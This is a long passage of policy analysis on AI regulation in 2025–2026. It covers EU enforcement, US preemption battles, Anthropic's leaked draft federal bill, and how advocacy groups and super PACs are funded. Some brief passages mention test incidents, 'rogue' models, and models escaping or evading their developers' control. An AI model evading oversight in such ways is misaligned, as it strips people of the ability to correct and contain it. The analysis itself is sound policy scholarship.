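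In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation on evaluating models and conducting such proceedings had been in force since August 10.

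Lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the two companies' incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said, however, that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code may matter here because its signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. That promise would make it harder for either company to argue that nobody expected such checks before release, though it can't extend the Act's reach.

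The code's drafters still have some influence over how the EU applies the rules. Bengio and three other former chairs and vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, belong to the panel of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. Most members work in universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research or civil society, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping human control. The panel gives outside experts a formal role in enforcement that doesn't depend on developers' approval.

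### How much the signatures were worth

Although the EU code is voluntary, its effect mostly did not depend on companies signing it. The duties behind it became binding in August 2025 whether or not anyone signed, and the text was final before the first signature. The AI Office also uses the code to judge companies that rejected it, such as Meta, which must either roughly follow the code or explain why another approach is as good.

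The claim is more convincing for the first year. Between August 2025 and August 2026 the Commission could not force companies to hand over information about their models. It says most of the relevant developers signed the code and began to carry it out, and that its AI Office received information and held compliance talks during that time. Some of this would have happened anyway, because developers knew fines were coming and the Act already required them to notify the Commission about their most advanced models. But without the signatures the office would probably have begun enforcement knowing less, and it would have had to negotiate separately with each company over what counted as adequate compliance.

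The code's practical success depended somewhat on the industry's support, but not on any single company's signature. The code survived Meta's refusal and xAI's partial refusal, and it would probably have survived the loss of one more large developer. A joint refusal by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would have been much more damaging. The Commission could have responded by making the code generally valid, but it might also have softened the text to win the companies back.

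The Act also changed the consequences of refusing to sign. An American developer that opposes a state bill may help defeat it and end up with no new duties. In Europe, Meta refused to sign but kept the same duties, faced the same maximum fine and gave up the simplest way of showing that it complied. Advocates who had helped win the binding law in 2023 could therefore press for a stricter code without needing every developer to accept it. They were weaker in the drafting, where companies had better access and the experts had reason to want the companies' signatures.

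## Federal law: where advocates and developers agreed and parted

Congress can override every state law described so far, so outside advocates have had to fight in Washington too. They have helped stop several attempts to preempt state AI laws, but they have not won a federal safety law for frontier models.

Stopping a federal bill is easier than passing one. A bill normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and the president's signature. Suppose, for illustration, that it has an independent 60 percent chance at each stage. Its chance of becoming law is then about 22 percent. A supporter who could guarantee success at one stage would raise that to 36 percent, but an opponent who could block one stage would defeat the bill. An alliance that can defeat a bill may therefore be unable to pass one.

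### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Because this was a budget bill, the Senate could pass it with a simple majority. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the clause, they would still need four Republicans.

Much of the pressure on those Republicans came from state officials. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected to the ban in mid-May, and 17 Republican governors objected in late June. These officials were defending their own states' powers, and Republican senators could not easily dismiss them as opponents of Trump or of business. Child-safety groups warned that the ban would undo laws against harmful chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Parents and civil society organizations also opposed the ban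 through Encode's open letters.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the senator who mattered most at the end. Her state has a law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses. Critics said the exemptions were too weak because they did not cover laws that placed an undue burden on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban, which the Senate approved by 99 votes to 1.

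That margin exaggerates the opposition. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban, because its supporters had nothing to gain from losing a public vote. The opponents' achievement was winning over a handful of Republicans.

Anthropic sided with the advocates. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* recounts that Dario Amodei, in a New York Times essay on June 5, urged lawmakers to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state regulation. The essay made it harder to claim that AI companies could not live with state laws, particularly as lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were reportedly asking the Senate to keep the freeze. But the attorneys general had written three weeks earlier, and Blackburn attributed her change of mind to the need to protect children and artists, not to anything a developer had said. Anthropic's opposition probably helped a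 little but probably wasn't necessary.

### Two provisions that Congress dropped in December 2025

Republican leaders tried again that November, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump called for a single federal standard. Attorneys general from 36 states and territories objected, as did several Republican governors, and in early December House leaders conceded that they lacked the support to include it.

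Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption effort since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

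The same defense bill is also a test of whether a developer's backing is enough to pass a measure. The Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division supported the act, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stricter AI policy. The Senate passed its version 77 to 20 in October 2025.

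Nvidia, whose sales the rule would have restricted, opposed it, and White House officials urged Congress to leave it out of the defense bill. The final bill didn't include the rule, even though a frontier developer, two of the world's largest technology companies and outside advocates had supported it.

The GAIN AI Act shows that a developer's support isn't sufficient, but the Act is weak evidence about what happens when a company endorses regulation of itself. The rule would have regulated Nvidia, while Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, which all buy large numbers of chips, could have gained from it. Lawmakers therefore had less reason to treat their support as a reluctant admission. Anthropic's support may even have hurt the bill's chances with the White House. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of spreading fear to shape regulation to its advantage.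 If lawmakers or officials distrust a company, its endorsement can make a bill less likely to pass, a possibility the monotonicity assumption rules out.

The defense bill left out both preemption, which most advocates opposed, and the chip rule, which some advocates supported, so the side that wanted no change won on both issues.

### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered advocates a trade in a 269-page draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In return, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's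 *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

Audits twice a year were more than any state required, but many of the groups that had fought preemption disliked the trade. Tech Times reported that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

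On June 10, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, and not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable within a few months. His main example was the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

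Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published at the same time, went well beyond the state transparency laws the company had endorsed. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a proposal to let governments block or deter the release of models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

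Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would set standards for those evaluators. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but not child-safety laws. OpenAI wanted a national standard of this kind, but that doesn't show that it endorsed the bill.

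In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was writing a Senate bill with Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Gold's sources called it the only bill with a chance before 2027. Four days later, the press described a Senate draft, apparently of the same bill, that paired preemption with a power to block unsafe models.

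Preemption and stronger federal rules had therefore become parts of the same package. Advocates who had simply opposed preemption in 2025 now had to judge how strong a federal law would need to be to justify losing the state laws. Anthropic had said publicly that it would apply a similar test.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says a company spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, which Anthropic had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers for months.

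The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Blocking a model would have taken several steps:

1. An independent evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and periodically assesses the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.
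2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a listed kind, it must tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department petitions a federal court and makes its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's, that the model is dangerous.
4. The court decides every question without deferring to either the department or the evaluator. It must consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

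No other agency or official could have suspended a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. It would have left states free to legislate on child safety and civil rights.

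Some parts of the draft were stronger than the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) praised the draft's security rules and its provisions for models that escape containment or automate AI research. But he argued that the draft was much weaker overall, and that stronger state laws were already on the way after a summer of incidents with rogue models.

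### What the critics objected to

The advocates' most serious objection was that the draft bill could have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the bill would have required the court to weigh the harm that an order stopping a model would do, but not the harm the public might suffer if the model stayed in use. The bill would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so an attorney general could no longer have asked a state judge to halt one. The federal government would have had to meet a demanding standard to halt it.

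Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, focused on the evaluators. The draft didn't require them to be licensed or meet minimum standards, so they could certify themselves. He predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The rule against paying for a particular result wouldn't fully prevent this, because an evaluator that finds too many problems can be paid in full and never hired again.

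Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic had supported in May, sets qualifications for auditors. The draft federal bill would have replaced the Illinois audit with one by self-certified evaluators. Advocates could therefore have lost their clearest win on content to a bill written by one of the companies that had helped them get it.

The draft would also have made the federal rules hard to strengthen later. Hashim wrote that the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model, and that with the state laws gone, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing frontier developers, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

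The numbers in the draft's threshold came from California's SB 53, where they define which risks a developer has to assess and disclose, and so limit how much paperwork it must produce. In Anthropic's draft, they would have limited when the government could act, and the danger also had to be imminent. A regulator might reasonably want a report on a risk long before it could prove to a judge that the danger was imminent.

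Critics objected to how little the draft offered in exchange for preemption, and to its limits on state courts. Preemption alone doesn't explain their anger, because several of them preferred the FRONTIER Act, which would override the same three state laws.

### Anthropic's defense and retreat

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within three days. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of his statement and answers it point by point. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's framework written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like in law. He added that the company's newer ideas about slowing AI development were not yet ready to be written as policy.

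On preemption, he compared the draft to federal laws on nuclear safety and medical devices, which also override some state rules. He said the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and state courts' power to hold companies liable, and favored the states wherever the text was ambiguous. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't constrain regulation. If he was right, refusing all preemption could mean no federal AI law.

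He defended the court procedure as a safeguard against abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, because earlier in 2026 an export control directive from the Trump administration had led it to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Cimino compared the procedure to the emergency orders that courts issue over workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the company, and that frontier AI calls for at least as much speed because some of its harms could be irreversible. He thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

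Cimino conceded most on preemption. He called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also agreed that the bar for blocking a model shouldn't be so high that nobody could ever use the power, and said it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold, but he proposed no new wording for either.

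Amodei went further on December 7, in a reply on X to a critic whose work on AI safeguards he praised. He admitted that his team had overstepped by turning a set of concepts into what looked like a complete bill, and that the preemption language was too broad. He had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He denied that Anthropic's position had changed. He said the company had always sought the strictest rules that were politically realistic, and that both opponents of regulation and safety advocates had criticized it for this. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news article that translates the post, lists what he promised to support. The table compares those promises with Anthropic's earlier proposals.

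| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's statements, Nov. 30 and Dec. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Governments can block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Only a federal court can, after Commerce proves an imminent risk above the threshold | Regulators can delay or stop a release on safety grounds |
| Outside checks | Mandatory independent tests | Self-certified evaluators, whom developers may pay | Mandatory tests and audits, with evaluators who have access like employees' |
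| State laws | No preemption without a rigorous federal law | Overrides state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Federal law mainly a floor, so states can go further |
| AI that develops its own successors | – | Some provisions on automated AI research | Waiting periods to slow the process |

The October draft did not translate the June framework faithfully. It turned the framework's broad power to block dangerous models into a narrow power with many conditions. One explanation is that the federal team wrote what it thought Congress might accept. Another is that the company protected its own interests once it had to choose exact words. Hashim and Mowshowitz both favor the second, and Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic seemed more afraid of a government using the rules against Anthropic than of one unable to enforce them against everyone. Both explanations could be true,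 and the text doesn't show which mattered more.

### What a developer's support is worth

A developer's support for one law is weak evidence of what it will accept in another. Anthropic supported all three state laws, then in October circulated a draft federal law that would have overridden the core of each. It had always said that it preferred federal law, and its June statement had left room for preemption, so the draft did not exactly break a promise. But the company could interpret "rigorous" in that statement however it chose, and advocates who relied on the statement would not have expected the draft.

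They learned of the draft only because someone leaked it. Had it stayed private, congressional offices could have used it as a model of what the most safety-minded developer considered strict enough, and critics would have found it harder to ask for more. Advocates can hold a company to a public endorsement, but the wording a company proposes to a legislator's staff usually stays private. The September cuts to SB 53 are hard to trace for the same reason.

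The episode is also good evidence that advocates can change a developer's stated position. On October 16 Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft a set of "sensible policies" that Congress should adopt. Three days later Cimino promised to rewrite part of it. Little else happened in between that could explain so quick a change, and he organized his statement around the critics' main complaints. Calvin and Bullock could make those complaints by reading a legal text closely, without a laboratory or a model.

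Amodei's move toward a federal floor in the following weeks is harder to attribute to advocates. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which made a weak preemptive law less likely to pass and gave Anthropic less reason to offer one. California was preparing stricter rules, and Anthropic was increasingly concerned about AI systems that improve themselves. Advocates' criticism may have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

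Advocates probably have more of this kind of power over Anthropic than over most companies, because Anthropic has built its reputation on asking for strict rules. The charge that its bill was weaker than one already before Congress was therefore embarrassing, though it would hardly have troubled Nvidia during the fight over chip exports. By December, advocates had won a change in what Anthropic said. Amodei wrote that it would soon be clear that the company would support the measures he had listed, but the bills it endorses or opposes in 2027 will be a better test of that support than his post.

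### After the midterm elections

Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside his company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). On December 2, a Utah legislator, the head of the trade association CCIA and EPIC's director were still debating whether Congress should preempt state laws at all (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

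Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. That will make preemption easier to stop, because their leaders can decline to bring a bill to a vote. It will help much less with passing the strong federal law some advocates want, which would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Trump, who has dismissed calls for AI regulation, could also veto it. Republicans may ask for preemption in return for their support. A developer's endorsement might help win some of them over, but only if they trust the developer, and Anthropic has spent much of 2026 in conflict with the administration.

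## How independent the outside advocates were

Asking whether advocates needed a developer's endorsement assumes that they were independent of the developer. If a developer paid for the campaign behind a law, the law could have depended on that company even without its endorsement.

An advocacy group can be independent of a developer in its funding, staff or positions. Its funding is independent if the group could carry on without donations from the developer or people who profit from it. Its staff are independent if its leaders don't work for the developer, own its shares or hope for a job there. Its positions are independent if it publicly opposes the developer when the two disagree.

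A group can be independent of developers in one way but not in others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI since 2023 for a salary of one dollar, a staff tie that involves almost no money. The center's advocacy arm sponsored SB 1047, so Elon Musk's support for the bill was less separate from the sponsors' campaign than it looked. However, Musk had called for AI regulation long before he founded xAI.

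### Who pays the sponsors

Encode says on its website that it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. It accepts donations from rank-and-file employees, and says it has received them from staff at all the frontier companies. The rule leaves a gap, because an early employee with shares may have more at stake in a company's success than a recently hired executive. It also doesn't cover outside investors.

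One of those investors, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is connected to several sponsors. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and he also pays for grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Encode names among its funders. The table combines the 2025 grants listed in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* with other known funding that has some link to a frontier developer.

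| Sponsor | Money | Link to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | $516,000 from Tallinn | Tallinn invested in Anthropic |
| Encode | Gifts from developers' employees, amounts not published | Donors work for frontier developers |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 from Tallinn | Tallinn invested in Anthropic |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund (SB 1047 only) | $772,000 from Tallinn | Tallinn invested in Anthropic |
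| Economic Security California Action | $1 million from the Ford Foundation to the affiliated Economic Security Project | Ford later bought Anthropic shares |

Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator and made some final adjustments. Almost all of Encode's grant came from a panel of three that included Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, were later among the sharpest critics of Anthropic's draft federal bill, so their criticisms were not entirely independent of each other.

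The same round of grants is evidence against the idea that Tallinn funds advocates to protect his investment. The recommendations included up to $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI. Such a halt would end Anthropic's main business. They also included $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors developers' safety practices.

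The Ford Foundation's link is weaker. It approved its grant in November 2023, for work on public options in the economy rather than AI legislation. It bought its Anthropic shares the following year, so the stake can't have motivated the grant. The bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling the shares, and Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought some in the same sale, along with the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Ford paid $5 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, or about 0.03 percent of the foundation's $16 billion, though the stake has probably grown since.

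Economic Security Project also has a historical link to Meta because Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped launch it, according to InfluenceWatch. But Hughes called on the government to break up Facebook in 2019, so donors don't necessarily support the companies that made them rich.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit brought by Musk, one of its co-founders, to investigate who was behind its critics. Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to Encode and other groups that had criticized it. One request concerned any role Musk had played in founding Encode, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

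The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports Calvin as saying that a sheriff served him a subpoena at home and that OpenAI also wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. KnowTechie reported that he called this intimidation, partly because legislators were still debating the bill, and that he said he had not handed over the documents.

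Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding. He wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI", according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI's questions about Musk's money were reasonable, since he owned a competitor and Encode had taken his side in court. Why OpenAI needed Encode's messages to lawmakers is less clear. Those messages could have revealed the sponsors' bargaining position on a bill that OpenAI was also lobbying Governor Newsom about.

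No published evidence shows that Musk or any other competitor paid for Encode's work. Encode's policy would exclude him as a funder because he runs xAI. The closest link is the Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode and received $10 million from Musk in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI.

In August 2025 a judge who had allowed some of OpenAI's document requests said the court was reconsidering because OpenAI was trying to obtain so much, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, at least temporarily avoided handing over everything OpenAI had requested. But when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A developer can therefore make it harder for a small group to oppose it, even without winning in court.

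### Two election networks

Much more money went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future and Public First are the two main networks.

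| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections) |
| Total raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |

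The totals come from two Axios reports, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network's super PACs, in two equal gifts in February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that most news coverage of the first gift assumed the opposite, and that neither organization corrected it until a reporter asked in April. Transformer thought the confusion probably helped Public First, because politicians who believed Anthropic's money was behind it would be less afraid to support regulation.

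The restriction may matter less than it seems. Nonprofits of this type usually have to keep election work below half of their spending, so a group with $20 million from other donors can spend just under $10 million on elections. If a company adds $20 million for public education only, the group can spend nearly all of its original $20 million on elections and still meet the limit.

Anthropic's employees did pay for campaigns directly. They gave the super PAC at the head of the network about $3.15 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics. An employee of Google DeepMind gave another $250,000. The tracker describes the network as funded mainly by Anthropic, but by Public First Action's own total, the company had given about a quarter of the money as of June and less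 than 40 percent after the July gift. The group doesn't have to name its other donors, so outsiders can't tell how many of them also work for Anthropic or own its shares.

Anthropic first gave to Public First Action in February 2026, after governors had signed both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so its gifts can't have caused those wins. Only the first gift came early enough to affect the Illinois legislature's passage of SB 315 in May.

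In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center treats neither network as an outsider. It counts more than $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups, and argues that a very small number of donors are trying to choose their own regulators. This fairly describes where the money came from, but the two networks wanted opposite policies.

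### Alex Bores's defeat

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary. OpenAI had said in December that it supported the RAISE Act, but six months later Leading the Future, partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was trying to defeat a legislator who helped write it. Brockman donated his own money, not the company's, but that distinction might not reassure a legislator deciding whether to take on the industry.

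Estimates of the total spending on the race differ because they count different committees. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also counted other groups that supported him. On either count, Bores's side spent considerably more than Leading the Future.

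Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote on June 23. The attacks may not have caused his loss, since Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Just before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support after Leading the Future began attacking him. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, so the attacks gained Leading the Future little on policy even if they decided the race.

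### Whether the money moved votes

A high win rate would not show that the spending worked. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains why, using the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in about 92 percent of its races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A committee that gives to likely winners will look powerful even if its money changes nothing, and so will a company that endorses only bills that are about to pass.

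The AI networks mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to such races. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network also lost, but Democrats did well everywhere that year, so the results are weak evidence of whether voters preferred one network's AI policy to the other's.

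AI was probably not the deciding issue for most voters. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

The spending could still have influenced politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that it was partly a signal to other legislators that Leading the Future would target those who regulated AI without the industry's input and that Public First would support those who led the push for regulation. Public First's money may have made it safer to sponsor an AI bill, even though its candidate lost the most expensive race.

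### An arm of one company, or donors who already agreed

Some critics suspect that Anthropic and its investors pay for advocacy that burdens the company's competitors. The funding does exist, and a group that relies on it may avoid a fight with its donors even if no one asks it to. Donors also affect which groups can afford to hire staff. Even if every group says what it believes, legislators may hear most from groups whose beliefs suit wealthy people in the AI industry.

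The sponsors' record fits better with donors choosing groups that already agreed with them than with the groups acting for Anthropic. In 2024 Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic opposed it as written, and they kept supporting provisions that Anthropic wanted to remove. In 2026 Encode attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill and helped force the company to retreat.

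This evidence is stronger for the state bills' sponsors than for Public First. Encode doesn't take money from Anthropic itself, so it didn't risk losing any corporate funding by opposing the company. Public First Action would risk much more by doing so. The best test of its independence would be a bill on which it and Anthropic disagreed.

Shared beliefs are another reason to doubt that advocates and developers act separately. Tallinn, Anthropic's founders and many of the advocates were worried about catastrophic risks from AI before any of these bills existed. That concern could have led to both the campaign for SB 53 and Anthropic's endorsement of it, without either causing the other.

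A legislator who knew this had reason to treat Anthropic's support for SB 53 more like support from a friendly advocate than from a reluctant company. OpenAI's support for SB 315 in Illinois was more surprising, and so more informative, because its president was helping to fund the other side.

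## Whether advocates need an ally that builds frontier models

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think that at least one frontier developer should share their worries. Anthropic is the main example. According to Hashim, it has argued for years that being a leader in AI gives it a say in Washington, which it can use to press for adequate rules. Anthropic gives similar reasons in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. It calls building a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet" because, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. It also says that commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

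For outside advocates, the case for having such an ally rests on four premises:

1. A frontier developer's endorsement improves policy outcomes.
2. Only frontier developers can provide this kind of help.
3. A safety-focused developer provides it more readily than others.
4. The gain is greater than the cost in concessions and in faster AI development.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. Someone who is 80 percent confident of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 41 percent confident that all four are true.

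### What an endorsement is worth

Newsom would probably have signed SB 53 without Anthropic's endorsement, so the bill is weak evidence that endorsements improve outcomes. An endorsement can still be useful even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Advocates can't know in advance which governor will hesitate, and a company's support may protect one demanding provision, as it probably did with the Illinois audit.

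It is also unclear how much the endorsed laws change. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a barebones framework, and that California cannot realistically make it provide as much detail as its competitors do. If he is right, Anthropic helped pass a law that barely affects one of the companies that disclose least. Bullock still approves of the law's light touch. He sees the three state laws as a foundation for stricter ones, so endorsing a mild law could prove useful later if the stricter laws follow.

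### AI laws that passed without a developer's support

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin introduced it in 2024 without an outside sponsor. Its supporters included the state's labor federation, an artists' association and the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure of training data, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The opponents included TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, and associations of banks and insurers. The committee named no frontier developer on either side, but KQED's *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry* reported that nearly every lobbying group for the major technology companies opposed the bill.

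The Assembly first passed the Training Data Transparency Act by 56 votes to 8. The final votes were 75–0 in the Assembly and 38–0 in the Senate, according to the Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk*. Support may have grown partly because of a concession. In June 2024 the bill covered AI systems in general, which worried companies that use simple prediction models, but the final law covers only generative AI. In September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed the training data bill even though the industry's associations had fought it and no developer had endorsed it.

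AB 2013 took effect in January 2026, and xAI sued to stop it. The company argues that the law compels it to speak and would expose trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on November 18 but had not ruled by November 28.

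Developers have disclosed little under the law so far. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) found that OpenAI and xAI had named only broad categories of data, such as public internet material and data from users. An illustrator can't tell from these summaries whether a particular drawing was in the training data. A developer's endorsement probably wouldn't have fixed this, since developers had good reason to prefer vague categories.

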